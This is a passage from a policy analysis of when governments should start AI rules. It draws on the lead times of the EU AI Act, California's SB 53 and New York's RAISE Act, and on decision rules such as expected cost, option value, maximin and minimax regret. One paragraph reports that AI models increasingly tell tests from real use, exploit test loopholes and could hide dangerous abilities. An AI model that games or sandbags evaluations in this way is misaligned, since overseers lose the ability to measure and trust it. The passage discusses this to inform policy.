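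The EU's AI Act applies in stages, as European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) sets out. The bans on certain uses of AI applied from February 2025, and the duties on general-purpose models from August 2025. The Commission could not fine the providers of those models until August 2026, when most of the other rules took effect.

The rules for high-risk systems have taken longest. They were originally due to apply in August 2026 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education, and in August 2027 to AI built into regulated products. Firms can show compliance by following harmonised standards, which turn the Act's general requirements into concrete procedures. The Commission asked two European standards bodies to write these in May 2023, over a year before the Act entered into force. The bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The first standard, on quality management,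 came out in October 2026, 41 months after the request, and the rest are still in development.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026, and the Council of the European Union (2026) adopted it on 29 June. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) sets the new dates at 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products. Its preamble attributes the delay to late standards and the slow creation of national authorities, but does not specify how much each contributed. The lack of standards alone would have been a serious problem, since none was ready by the original date. Firms may comply without them, but must then work out for themselves what the law requires.

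The new regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the high-risk rules would have applied. It delayed the rules for stand-alone systems by 16 months, almost as long as the 17 months between the fast and slow arrival dates in the illustrative case. An error in the lead time can therefore matter about as much as the disagreement over the doubling time. If the standard deviation is 7 months for the arrival date, as estimated earlier, and 6 months for the lead time, and the two are independent, the start-by date has a standard deviation of about 9 months.

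The grace period also exempts some systems after the rules start to apply. If a firm has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before then, it can keep selling that type without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A similar clause in a rule on automated AI research could exempt the systems that made the rule necessary, if they came out shortly before it applied.

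### California and New York

California's SB 53 makes large AI developers publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. According to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the bill's sponsor introduced it on 7 January 2025 and it became law on 29 September. It took effect in January 2026, just under 12 months after its introduction.

That figure leaves out earlier work. MultiState's *The RAISE Act* notes that SB 53 at first left out the safety reporting in SB 1047, a bill California's governor had vetoed in September 2024, and contained only two of its less controversial parts. The lead time was 23 months counting from the introduction of SB 1047 in February 2024. The 2024 debate had already covered many of the same issues, which probably helped the legislature move quickly in 2025.

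New York's RAISE Act has similar aims. A member of the state Assembly introduced it on 5 March 2025, and Plural Policy's *S 6953* (2025) records that both houses had passed it by 12 June, 14 weeks later. It did not reach the governor until 9 December. She signed it ten days later, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports her objection that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", and the legislature agreed to amend it.

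The replacement, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the first text and moved the effective date from 90 days after signing to 1 January 2027. The governor signed it on 27 March 2026. New York took three months to pass the first bill and another nine and a half to settle the law's contents.

The table converts these lead times into doublings. AI progressed more slowly during the AI Act's early years, so the last two columns show how far AI would advance if a new rule took as long.

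| Rule | Counted from | Binding from | Months | Doublings at 3.6 months | Doublings at 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | January 2025 | January 2026 | 12 | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| SB 53, counting SB 1047 | February 2024 | January 2026 | 23 | 6.4 | 3.3 |
| RAISE Act | March 2025 | January 2027 | 22 | 6.1 | 3.1 |
| AI Act, bans | April 2021 | February 2025 | 45 | 12.5 | 6.4 |
| AI Act, general-purpose models | April 2021 | August 2025 | 51 | 14.2 | 7.3 |
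| AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems, original date | April 2021 | August 2026 | 63 | 17.5 | 9.0 |
| AI Act, stand-alone high-risk systems, new date | April 2021 | December 2027 | 79 | 21.9 | 11.3 |
| AI Act, high-risk AI in products, new date | April 2021 | August 2028 | 87 | 24.2 | 12.4 |

The figure of 51 months overstates the time spent on general-purpose models, because the 2021 proposal had no chapter on them.

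The kind of rule explains much of the difference. SB 53 could give firms just three months because it required little that was new to them. New York's legislature notes in the RAISE Act's findings that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily. The AI Act's high-risk rules, by contrast, require firms to design and document products in new ways. A rule requiring companies to report on automated research might take one or two years, while one requiring them to pass a technical assessment first could take four or more.

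### Start-by dates for the illustrative case

Using the earlier notation, with a doubling time of T months, n doublings left and a lead time of L months,

start-by date = today + (T × n) − L

A negative number of months means the date has passed. The last column of the table uses the earlier distribution of arrival times, with 10th and 90th percentiles of 18 and 35 months.

| Lead time | Start-by date, doubling time 3.6 months | Start-by date, doubling time 7 months | Chance of being in time if work starts in December 2026 |
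|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | June 2027 | November 2028 | over 99% |
| 24 months | June 2026 | November 2027 | 57% |
| 48 months | June 2024 | November 2025 | under 1% |

With a 12-month lead time, the government still has at least six months to spare at either rate, but with a 48-month lead time it is already too late at both. Which doubling time is right affects whether the government is late only if the lead time is between 18 and 35 months. The RAISE Act's lead time falls in that range, as does SB 53's if the time spent on SB 1047 is included.

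A government that starts a 24-month rule now will have it in force in December 2028. At the slow rate, the rule will be 11 months early, when the best system has a time horizon of about 690 hours. At the fast rate, it will be six months late, when the best system has a horizon of about 6,500 hours, more than three times the capability threshold. To be on time at the fast rate, the government would have had to start when the horizon was 20 hours, about a hundredth of the threshold.

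The table's last column assumes that the trend stays exponential. With the earlier 20% chance that AI speeds up its own development and 10% chance of a compute slowdown, the figures in that column become about 80%, 50% and 10%. The 12-month rule is no longer almost certain to be ready before the threshold is reached, because the accelerated trend gets there in nine and a half months.

### Which stages a government can shorten in advance

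Suppose the 24 months consist of three for drafting, nine for passage, nine for writing guidance and building the enforcement body, and three for the grace period. Officials could finish the draft before anyone decides to adopt it, then write the guidance and hire staff while the legislature debates. The lead time from the decision to adopt would then be 12 months, and the start-by date at the fast rate would move from June 2026 to June 2027.

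An enabling power, which lets an agency make detailed rules later without returning to the legislature, shortens the process further. For example, the RAISE Act lets New York's new office consider additional reporting requirements by regulation if it wants more information from developers. With such a power, a rule might need four months for consultation and three for firms to prepare. A seven-month rule started by late February 2027 would be in force in time even under the accelerated trend, while a 12-month rule started today would be too late.

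Under the EU treaties, the Commission can use delegated powers only to change "non-essential elements" of a law, so a ban or a major new duty still needs approval from Parliament and the Council. Legislators can also withdraw powers, as when the Digital Omnibus removed three of the Commission's powers to adopt implementing acts.

Governments can hire staff early if they have a budget and a legal mandate. New York placed its AI oversight office inside an existing financial regulator and charged its costs to developers, but *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026) reported the first full-time appointment only in September 2026, nine months after the governor signed the RAISE Act. The registration portal opened on 10 November. *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the attorney general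 announced an enforcement unit a week later, about six weeks before the law takes effect.

Reusing existing institutions can save some of this time. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange confidential safety reports over a platform that financial regulators already use. Similarly, for 18 months from July 2026, the EU allows bodies that already assess products under its other laws to assess high-risk AI systems too, under certain conditions.

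Technical standards are harder to speed up. The Commission requested them early but received the first one 41 months later. If a rule on automated AI research depended on a standard that took as long, work would have had to start by January 2025 at the fast rate and June 2026 at the slow one. Such a rule should therefore rely on something quicker. For general-purpose models, the EU uses a code of practice, and by October 2026 the Commission had not yet asked for standards. The code is faster to write, but following it doesn't give firms the legal presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would.

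Preparation can't guarantee political agreement. A finished draft may reach the legislature quickly and then wait for months, as the RAISE Act did between its passage and its delivery to the governor. Firms can't fully prepare for a duty whose wording may change, but they need less time if it matches one they already meet. New York's amendments brought the RAISE Act closer to California's law, so developers covered by both have less new work.

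### What speed costs in scrutiny

The Digital Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to entry into force, compared with 39 for the original Act. But it mostly changed dates and details, with a hard deadline approaching. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU only postponed the problem without fixing a law that is too demanding for high-risk systems. Whether or not the law is too strict, lawmakers who must finish before a deadline have little time to reconsider its substance.

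The Omnibus also produced one new prohibition quickly. Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules* describes a ban on AI tools that make non-consensual "nudified" images, which followed a scandal involving xAI's chatbot Grok. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, about a year after the Commission proposed the package. It was narrow, addressed a harm people had already seen, and could be added to a bill already in progress. A rule on automated AI research would have none of these advantages unless a government had prepared it beforehand.

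New York shows how a fast vote can lead to delays later. The governor's complaint about specificity suggests that a longer debate might have caught problems before the vote. Berman and Oberfield (2025) report in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* that her changes also considerably reduced the law's reach, so part of the delay was a dispute over how strict it should be.

Enabling powers have a different drawback. Legislators vote before they know exactly what the agency will require, and unelected officials later decide the details. A government can reduce this problem by publishing the draft rule and consulting on it when it asks for the power. Researchers and firms then have months to find mistakes, and legislators can see how the agency plans to use the power before they grant it. The agency would still need a short second consultation if AI systems had changed much by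 the time it acted.

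## When does it pay to act early, and when to wait for evidence?

A government that needs 24 months to put a rule in place has to decide whether to start before it knows which doubling time will hold. The decision depends on how much harm each month of lateness does compared with each month of earliness. In the illustrative case, starting in December 2026 makes sense if a late month does at least 1.3 times as much harm as an early one. Waiting for better evidence makes more sense for rules that a government can make quickly, because the evidence then arrives while there is still time to use it.

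### The expected-cost rule

Suppose that each month in which the rule is in force before the trend reaches 2,048 hours costs a, the **early cost**. It covers what firms spend on compliance, useful work that the rule blocks, and damage from badly designed provisions. Each month after the arrival date without the rule costs b, the **late cost**, which is the harm the rule would have prevented. If the rule comes into force in month x and the trend arrives in month t, the expected cost is

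C(x) = a × E[max(t − x, 0)] + b × E[max(x − t, 0)]

where E is the average over all possible arrival dates.

To find the best x, consider postponing the rule by one month. Let F(x) be the chance that the trend has arrived by month x. With probability 1 − F(x) it has not, and the government saves a. With probability F(x) it has, and the government loses b. Postponing pays as long as a(1 − F(x)) is larger than bF(x), so the expected cost is lowest when the two are equal:

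F(x) = a/(a + b)

The rule should therefore come into force at the a/(a + b) quantile of the arrival distribution. Shops use the same formula to decide how much perishable stock to order. The table applies this formula to the earlier distribution, which has a median of 25 months, and uses a lead time of 24 months.

| Cost of a late month compared with an early one | Quantile | Target date | Start work |
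|---|---|---|---|
| 9 times | 10% | month 18 (June 2028) | June 2026 |
| 3 times | 25% | month 21 (September 2028) | September 2026 |
| 1.3 times | 43% | month 24 (December 2028) | now |
| equal | 50% | month 25 (January 2029) | January 2027 |
| one third | 75% | month 30 (June 2029) | June 2027 |

A government that thinks acting too late is nine times as bad as acting too early should have begun six months ago, while one that thinks acting too early is three times as bad as acting too late can wait six months. Few governments could put a figure on either harm, but to use the ratio of 1.3 they only have to judge whether acting too late is clearly worse than acting too early.

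A small error in the target date does little harm, but a large one can do a lot. If regulating a month late is as harmful as regulating a month early, aiming for month 24 instead of month 25 raises the expected harm by less than 2%. If a month late is nine times as harmful, a government that starts now and reaches month 24 faces expected harm equal to regulating 19 months early, compared with 10 months if it had started in June.

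To insure against acting too late, a government might aim for the 10% quantile of its forecast for when a capability will arrive. It would then expect to be early nine times out of ten, so critics will usually be able to say afterwards that the rule came too soon. That wouldn't show that the decision was wrong, just as a year without a fire doesn't show that fire insurance was a waste.

The table treats the lead time as certain. If it has a standard deviation of six months, as assumed earlier, the government that considers a late month nine times as bad as an early one should have started about nine months ago instead of six. The possibility that the trend changes matters more. With a 20% chance that AI speeds up its own development and a 10% chance of a compute slowdown, a 24-month rule is worth starting now even if late and early months are equally bad. For a 12-month rule, a late month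 would have to be about 450 times as bad as an early one to justify starting today under the original distribution, but only four times as bad once the chance of acceleration is included.

### When lateness gets worse with time

The formula assumes that every month of delay does the same harm. But the best system's time horizon keeps growing after it passes 2,048 hours, so the tenth month without a rule may be much more dangerous than the first. In *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025) compare this to a pandemic, where a lockdown does the most good before anyone knows how bad the disease is. They argue that when a risk spreads quickly and exponentially, the harm from delay tends to multiply, while the burden of early action tends to grow linearly.

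If late costs grow, the government should pay b for the first late month and more for each later one. The condition becomes

a(1 − F(x)) = b × E[g(x − t), counting only cases where t < x]

where g(s) is how many times more a month costs when the rule is already s months late. Suppose that the late cost doubles every five months, which is the middle doubling time.

| Cost of the first late month compared with an early one | Target if late costs are constant | Target if they double every five months |
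|---|---|---|
| 9 times | month 18 | month 17 |
| equal | month 25 | month 23 |
| one third | month 30 | month 26 |

If the harm from acting late grows with the length of the delay, a government that already fears lateness hardly changes its plans, because its early target makes a long delay unlikely. The effect is largest for a government that mainly fears acting too soon, which cuts its planned wait beyond the median from five months to one.

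Some harms happen once and can't be reversed, such as the release of a dangerous system whose weights anyone can copy. Being late then causes a fixed loss K, however long the delay. Postponing the rule by a month avoids a, the loss from one month of acting early, but risks K, so the government should stop postponing when the chance that the trend arrives in the next month reaches a/K. At month 18 that chance is about 4%, or 1 in 24, so month 18 is the right target if K equals the loss from 24 months of acting early.

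Kolt and colleagues argue by analogy and don't measure the cost of delaying AI regulation. They also limit the argument to systems so interconnected that failures in one spread to others. An AI company's research department may not fit that description, although a self-accelerating research process would. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster*, suggests a way to get numbers. The US federal government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. The prices would be rough, but a ratio of 1.3 doesn't require precise ones.

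### What a year of waiting teaches

Waiting has a benefit that the quantile rule leaves out, which is that the government learns how fast the trend is moving. After m months, the fast trend has gone through m/3.6 doublings and the slow one through m/7. The difference is

m/3.6 − m/7 = 0.135m doublings

After six months, the two trends differ by 0.8 doublings, so the fast trend's time horizon is 1.75 times the slow one's. After a year, they differ by 1.6 doublings, or a factor of three. In the illustrative case, the best system in December 2027 would have a time horizon of about 645 hours on the fast trend and 210 hours on the slow one.

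A threefold gap between the trends should be visible even with poor measurements. Suppose each measurement has a 95% chance of being within a factor of two of the truth, and the errors in two measurements are independent. A government that compares today's horizon with a later one and picks the trend closer to the observed change would choose wrongly about 28% of the time if it waited six months and 13% if it waited a year.

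But those figures depend on researchers still being able to measure the best systems. Distinguishing 645 hours from 210 requires tasks that would take a person weeks or months, and existing test suites have few of those. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), which more than 100 experts helped to write, adds that AI models have become better at telling tests from real use and at exploiting loopholes in tests. A model that recognizes a test could hide a dangerous ability, and one that exploits a loophole could appear to have a dangerous ability it lacks. If measurement falls behind, a government that waits a year for evidence could learn very little.

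The lead time determines how useful the new information is. The table compares four plans for a 24-month rule and gives their losses in early months. It assumes that the fast and slow trends are equally likely and that six months of data will show for certain which one holds. The second assumption favors waiting.

| Plan | Fast trend (month 18) | Slow trend (month 35) | Expected cost, equal costs | Expected cost, lateness 9 times worse |
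|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start now and keep to the date | 6 months late | 11 months early | 8.5 | 32.5 |
| Start now, postpone the date if the trend is slow | 6 months late | on time | 3 | 27 |
| Wait six months, then time the work to the trend | 12 months late | on time | 6 | 54 |
| Wait a year, then start | 18 months late | 1 month late | 9.5 | 85.5 |

Waiting six months is better than starting now with a fixed date if each month of being late does less than 1.8 times as much harm as each month of being early. This threshold is higher than 1.3 because the government can use what it learns while waiting. If it waits a year, it learns even more, but by then it has to start immediately whichever trend holds, so the extra knowledge doesn't affect its decision.

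Starting now with the option to postpone is better than the other plans. The government drafts the rule while it learns, and has until shortly before month 24 to decide. This plan assumes that the unfinished work costs little and that postponing is easy. The EU needed a new regulation to postpone its high-risk rules, so a government that wants this option should write it into the rule from the start.

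For a 12-month rule, waiting is clearly better. After six months, the government can start at once if the trend is fast, or in November 2028 if it is slow, and be on time in both cases.

### Option value

In the table, the freedom to postpone saves an expected 5.5 early months, however harmful lateness is, because it removes the 11 early months on the slow trend, which has a probability of one half. Economists call this benefit option value. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) developed the idea for decisions about wild land, and Claude Henry published a similar result the same year. A developer who waits can still build later, but can't restore the land after building on it. If the developer will learn more about the land's worth in the meantime, leaving it alone is worth more than its value calculated from today's averages. Environmental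 economists call the extra amount quasi-option value.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business in *Investment Under Uncertainty* (1994). A firm that builds a factory gives up the chance to see how the market turns out before committing, so waiting may be the better choice even when the factory's expected profit is positive. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) examines how this relates to the environmental version.

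The value of waiting depends on what information will arrive and when. Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, points out that Arrow and Fisher assumed information arrives with time whatever the decision-maker does. Some information about AI will, since researchers will keep measuring time horizons. Other information, such as how much of an AI company's research its own systems do, arrives only if a government demands it. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, proved that in a simple choice between developing and not developing, option value can't exceed the value of the information. Data that come too late to change a decision therefore add no reason to wait.

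Option value favours whichever choice keeps more possibilities open, so it can support early regulation as well as waiting. It is often used to argue against early regulation because laws are hard to repeal, but the OECD notes that both the benefits a policy protects and the costs of the policy itself can be irreversible. A law that creates an inspection industry and firms that profit from it may never be repealed. Releasing an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download and run, is also permanent because the developer can't recall the copies. If automated research produces much more capable systems within a few months, a government can't return to the earlier level of capability either.

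*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models an AI firm that cannot undo increases in the scale of its technology. The firm can learn about dangers by scaling up or by letting time pass at the current scale. It learns quickly by scaling up, while waiting is safe but delays the benefits. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator and is more willing to take risks, because it doesn't bear all the harm or because it keeps an outsized share of the gains.

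Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best guaranteed result by capping how far the firm may scale in each period and adjusting the cap as evidence comes in. The regulator sets the cap at the level it would choose based on its own information. The firm will go slower only if it has private reasons for caution, and since society is more cautious than the firm, those reasons also justify going slower from society's point of view. The regulator will still want to follow this policy later, so the policy doesn't depend on a promise to ignore new evidence.

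The proof assumes that a regulator can observe the scale of the technology and enforce the cap, and it doesn't determine where the cap should be. Koh and Sanguanmoo think the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on "giant AI experiments" looks premature in hindsight, because more powerful systems have not caused significant harm and scaling them has taught researchers a great deal. What researchers learned supports this view, but the absence of harm is weaker evidence, because early rules usually look unnecessary afterwards, even when they were justified.

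### The dilemma of control

Waiting can also make a rule harder to pass. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge argued that a technology is easiest to control when it is new, before people know which effects to prevent. By the time they know, control has become slow and expensive. *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains that people and institutions adjust their behaviour to a technology, and those with an interest in its survival then resist control.

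In the illustrative case, growing opposition would lengthen the lead time while the government waits. If it adds half a month for every month of delay, a government that waits six months brings its rule into force nine months later than if it had acted at once. The extra three months alone would cancel much of the benefit of what it learned. The AI industry's lobbying has grown with its revenue, but nobody has measured how much this slows legislation. The RAISE Act's nine-month dispute over wording suggests that the effect could be several months.

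*Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty* argues that Collingridge's problem isn't a true dilemma. Collingridge himself thought it could be managed by favouring decisions that are easy to correct if they turn out to be mistaken. Examples include a rule with a date that officials can move and a rule that expires unless the legislature renews it, although an expiry date also gives opponents a scheduled chance to end a rule that works.

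### The dispute over evidence

The best-known statement of the problem for AI is the "evidence dilemma", a term from the International AI Safety Report, first published in January 2025. According to the 2026 edition, acting too early can mean "entrenching ineffective interventions", while waiting for conclusive data can leave society exposed to serious harm. *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes no policy recommendations. It describes slower progress, progress at the current rate and dramatic acceleration as all plausible by 2030, so governments can't expect experts to settle the question by agreeing on a forecast.

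Many people in the debate want strong evidence before governments act. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects several examples. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, he said that regulation must be based on empirical evidence. The investor Martin Casado wanted governments to first understand what risks AI adds to those of existing computer systems. Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers wrote in 2024 that policies that commit a government heavily should meet a high standard of evidence.

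Casper and colleagues reply that the evidence is biased. Companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot had threatened users. Researchers study what they can easily measure, and many depend on money from the industry. A record without accidents can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and engineers had discounted warnings partly because of that record. For decades, tobacco and fossil fuel companies called for more research to delay regulation.

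This history shows that some people ask for evidence in bad faith, but it gives no reason to think that Bommasani's group did. The stronger part of the argument distinguishes substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. Process rules might require developers to register models, assess risks, report incidents or protect whistleblowers. Casper and colleagues accept that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to hurry process rules, because these produce the missing evidence. They list 15 process measures. By their count in February 2025, the EU had enacted nine in full and the United States had one, a government AI safety institute.

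The quantile rule gives much the same answer. Acting early on process rules has a low cost, since they mostly require paperwork, so their target date is early. They also need to take effect before the decision they inform. A reporting rule with a 12-month lead time would be in force in December 2027, six months before the trend reaches 2,048 hours at the fast rate. But if a government waited to read the reports before starting work on a binding rule with a 24-month lead time, that rule would take effect only in December 2029, a month after the trend reaches 2,048 hours at the slow rate.

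According to Transformer's *Dario Amodei's warnings don't add up*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to begin with transparency laws like SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and to base stricter laws on what they reveal. He fears that overly prescriptive laws would become "safety theater" and be hard to undo. The main objection, which the article raises, is that this is too slow for someone who expects powerful AI in one or two years. Amodei's fear is reasonable, as the first text of the RAISE Act shows. But a government can draft the stricter law while it waits for the first reports, and settle the details once it has read them.

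Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) accepts that precautions based on little evidence are more likely to do harm, but rules out waiting for conclusive evidence where the harm could be severe. It addresses risks now if the AI capabilities they depend on are close, and defers the others until there is more evidence about those capabilities. Deferring a risk is safe only if someone will recognize it in time to respond. A company may be able to do this, but a government with a 24-month lead time would have to recognize the risk that far ahead, when the evidence is likely to be weak.

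### Making lateness cheaper

A government can also reduce the damage if its rule comes too late. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, argue that societal resilience is the most neglected defence against AI risks and should become central. Resilience is the ability to absorb and recover from harm, for instance through better-protected infrastructure and institutions that can respond to new threats. They expect AI to improve quickly, but think human and organisational change will determine how fast it affects society. They also think slowing AI down can gain valuable time, as long as preserving the status quo doesn't become a goal in itself.

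In the illustrative case, resilience lowers b, the loss from each late month. If it made a late month three times as bad as an early one, instead of nine times, the target would move from month 18 to month 21, and the start-by date from June to September 2026. Resilience also helps however fast AI capabilities grow, so the government doesn't need to know the doubling time before it invests. For example, protecting a hospital's computers is useful whether AI systems reach 2,048 hours in 2028 or 2031.

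Slow adoption gives regulators little extra time to respond to automated AI research, because an AI company can use its own systems the day it finishes training them. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) argues that AI spreads through many parts of the economy long after developers create it. Kapoor and colleagues have a different reason to doubt an imminent takeoff. They asked AI agents to carry out open-ended research, and expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the resulting papers. This is evidence that AI will take longer to do the kind of work that matters most, though the agents will improve, and AI can speed up research while people still do the open-ended part.

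Early safety research may have a similar advantage to resilience. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a regulator that can either move computing power into safety research early or delay AI development late. Across ten versions of the safety technology, moving computing power early lowered risk most consistently, because what researchers learned early protected every later AI model. The advantage shrinks when that knowledge becomes less useful as AI systems change.

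## How can a government choose when nobody agrees on the probabilities?

The expected-cost rule needs a probability for every possible arrival date. The government assumed one distribution in the illustrative case, but an AI company, a trade ministry and a safety campaigner would probably each assume a different one. Statisticians and economists have been designing rules for such situations since the 1940s. These rules need less information than a full distribution, but their results can depend heavily on which futures the government considers.

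### Deep uncertainty

*Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003), a RAND study, defines **deep uncertainty** as a situation in which the parties to a decision don't know, or cannot agree on, the model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes. The timing of an AI rule involves all three. Forecasters disagree about whether the trend is a straight line, an upward curve or an S-curve that levels off, and these all fit METR's data about equally well. They also disagree about how likely the recent pace is to continue. Governments, companies and campaigners disagree about how much worse it is to regulate a month late than a month early.

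Asking experts doesn't settle the probabilities. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers with similar training, working in the same organisation with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing. Rewording a survey question can move the answer by 10 to 15 years, even when the definition of the milestone stays the same.

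A government could pick one forecast and plan around it. Manski (2026), in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, calls the temptation to do so "the lure of incredible certitude". One form of it is "dueling certitudes", in which experts make contradictory predictions from different assumptions and each side states its own as fact. Confident forecasts based on 3.6 months and on 7 months would be an example. Manski also rejects the usual way to choose among theories that fit the data, which is to prefer the simplest, because he knows of no serious reason to think that simpler theories are more likely to be true. On that view, a government has no reason to base a law on a straight line just because it is simpler than a curve.

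### Maximin and minimax regret

Suppose the government needs 24 months to bring a rule into force. It can start now and have the rule in force in month 24, or start in month 12 and have it in force in month 36. Each month the rule is early counts as a loss of 1, and each month it is late counts as a loss of 4.

Abraham Wald proposed the **maximin** rule, set out in *Statistical Decision Functions* (1950), which picks the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If the trend could arrive in either month 18 or month 35, the worst cost is 24 for starting now and 72 for waiting, so under maximin the government starts now.

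Leonard Savage, reviewing Wald's work in 1951, objected that unavoidable losses should not count against a choice. For example, if the trend arrives in month 18, the government loses 24 even if it starts today. Savage's alternative, **minimax regret**, subtracts the unavoidable loss. Regret is the loss from a choice minus the loss from the best choice the decision-maker could have made knowing the future, and the decision-maker picks the option with the smallest maximum regret. In the table, the best choice means the best start date from today onwards, including dates other than the two options.

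| Arrival | Best start date | Cost of starting now | Cost of waiting 12 months | Regret of starting now | Regret of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 18 (June 2028) | now | 24 | 72 | 0 | 48 |
| Month 35 (November 2029) | in 11 months | 11 | 4 | 11 | 4 |
| Month 120 (December 2036) | in 96 months | 96 | 84 | 96 | 84 |

With only the first two arrival dates, the maximum regret is 11 for starting now and 48 for waiting, so the government starts now. Adding the third date raises the maximums to 96 for starting now and 84 for waiting, so the government waits. Its choice changes only because it now thinks progress might slow to one doubling every two years, even though the fast trend and its dangers are the same as before.

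The choice switches from starting now to waiting once the slowest scenario falls later than month 72, or December 2032. If it falls at month 72, starting now means being 48 months early, and the regret from that equals the regret from waiting if the trend is fast. If a late month is b times as bad as an early one, the switch comes at month 24 + 12b. That would be month 36 if late and early months were equally bad, and month 132 if a late month were nine times as bad.

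In the illustrative example, some of the slow cases fall on both sides of month 72. On the slow trend, a compute slowdown puts arrival in month 57, which leaves the choice unchanged, while requiring an 80% success rate on real company work puts it in month 94, which reverses the choice. People who accept the same doubling times can therefore disagree about whether to start work on the rule now because they define the capability threshold differently.

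The switch is abrupt only because the government has just two options. If it can start in any month, the minimax-regret start date is (S − 24)/5 months from now, where S is the latest possible arrival month and the earliest is month 18. That is about two months from now if S is 35, and about 19 months if S is 120.

### Who decides which futures count?

Savage saw several of these faults himself. According to Lempert and colleagues, he recognised that the rule could be undemocratic, because a view carries the same weight whether one person holds it or a hundred. He also saw that participants could manipulate the result by misstating their beliefs, and that improbable but extreme events could produce clearly unreasonable choices. Savage recommended the rule for groups that are vague about probabilities and have at least one option whose largest loss everyone finds acceptable. In the example,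 a maximum regret of 84 or 96 early months doesn't meet that condition.

The minimax regret choice also depends on which options are compared. Suppose the government measures regret only against the better of its two options, starting now and waiting. Starting now has regrets of 0, 7 and 12 for the three arrival dates and waiting has 48, 0 and 0, so the government starts now, however slow the third scenario is. Now add a third option, starting in 96 months. Nobody would choose it, because it would be disastrous on the fast trend, but it is the best option if the trend arrives in month 120. Including it restores the regrets of 96 for starting now and 84 for waiting, so the government waits. A published regret table therefore has to state which options regret is measured against.

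Maximin doesn't have this problem, because it uses only costs. But it is even more open to the objection that the worst scenario determines the choice. In a 1975 example from the economist John Harsanyi, someone in New York can take a dull, badly paid job there or an excellent one in Chicago that requires a flight. The plane might crash, so maximin selects the dull job, however unlikely a crash is.

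In AI policy, the worst-case scenario can favor either regulating early or waiting. Suppose the government also considers the accelerated trend, which reaches 2,048 hours in nine and a half months.

| Arrival months considered | Choice under maximin (worst costs, now and waiting) | Choice under minimax regret (maximum regrets, now and waiting) |
|---|---|---|
| 18, 35 | start now (24, 72) | start now (11, 48) |
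| 18, 35, 120 | wait (96, 84) | wait (96, 84) |
| 9.5, 18, 35, 120 | start now (96, 106) | wait (96, 84) |

The two decision rules give different answers in the last row. An even faster trend increases the loss from late regulation, which matters for maximin. But the government could not have avoided most of that loss by starting today, so the regret from waiting stays at 48, equivalent to 12 late months.

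Supporters of worst-case planning reply that it suits only some decisions. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein limits it to catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate, and wants governments to choose the cheapest effective precautions. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that this "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" would justify regulating AI even without conclusive evidence of an existential threat. The limit answers Harsanyi's objection about flying, because the risk of flying is small and well known. It doesn't settle when a rule should start, because delaying AI could also have very bad consequences, such as a slower cure for a disease. Chorev and Predd's *America Should Assume the Worst About AI* (2025) applies worst-case planning to national security and has the same difficulty, because planners still have to decide which outcome is the worst.

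### Using a set of probabilities

Maximin and minimax regret don't use probabilities, although the government usually knows something about them. Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989) sets out a rule that uses this partial knowledge. The decision-maker keeps every probability distribution that seems reasonable, works out the expected result of each option under each one, and picks the option whose worst expected result is best.

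Their rule explains a puzzle that Daniel Ellsberg described in 1961. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Most people would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single set of probabilities fits both preferences. If the share of black balls can be anything from zero to two thirds, red has a better worst case than black, and "black or yellow", which always covers 60 balls, has a better worst case than "red or yellow".

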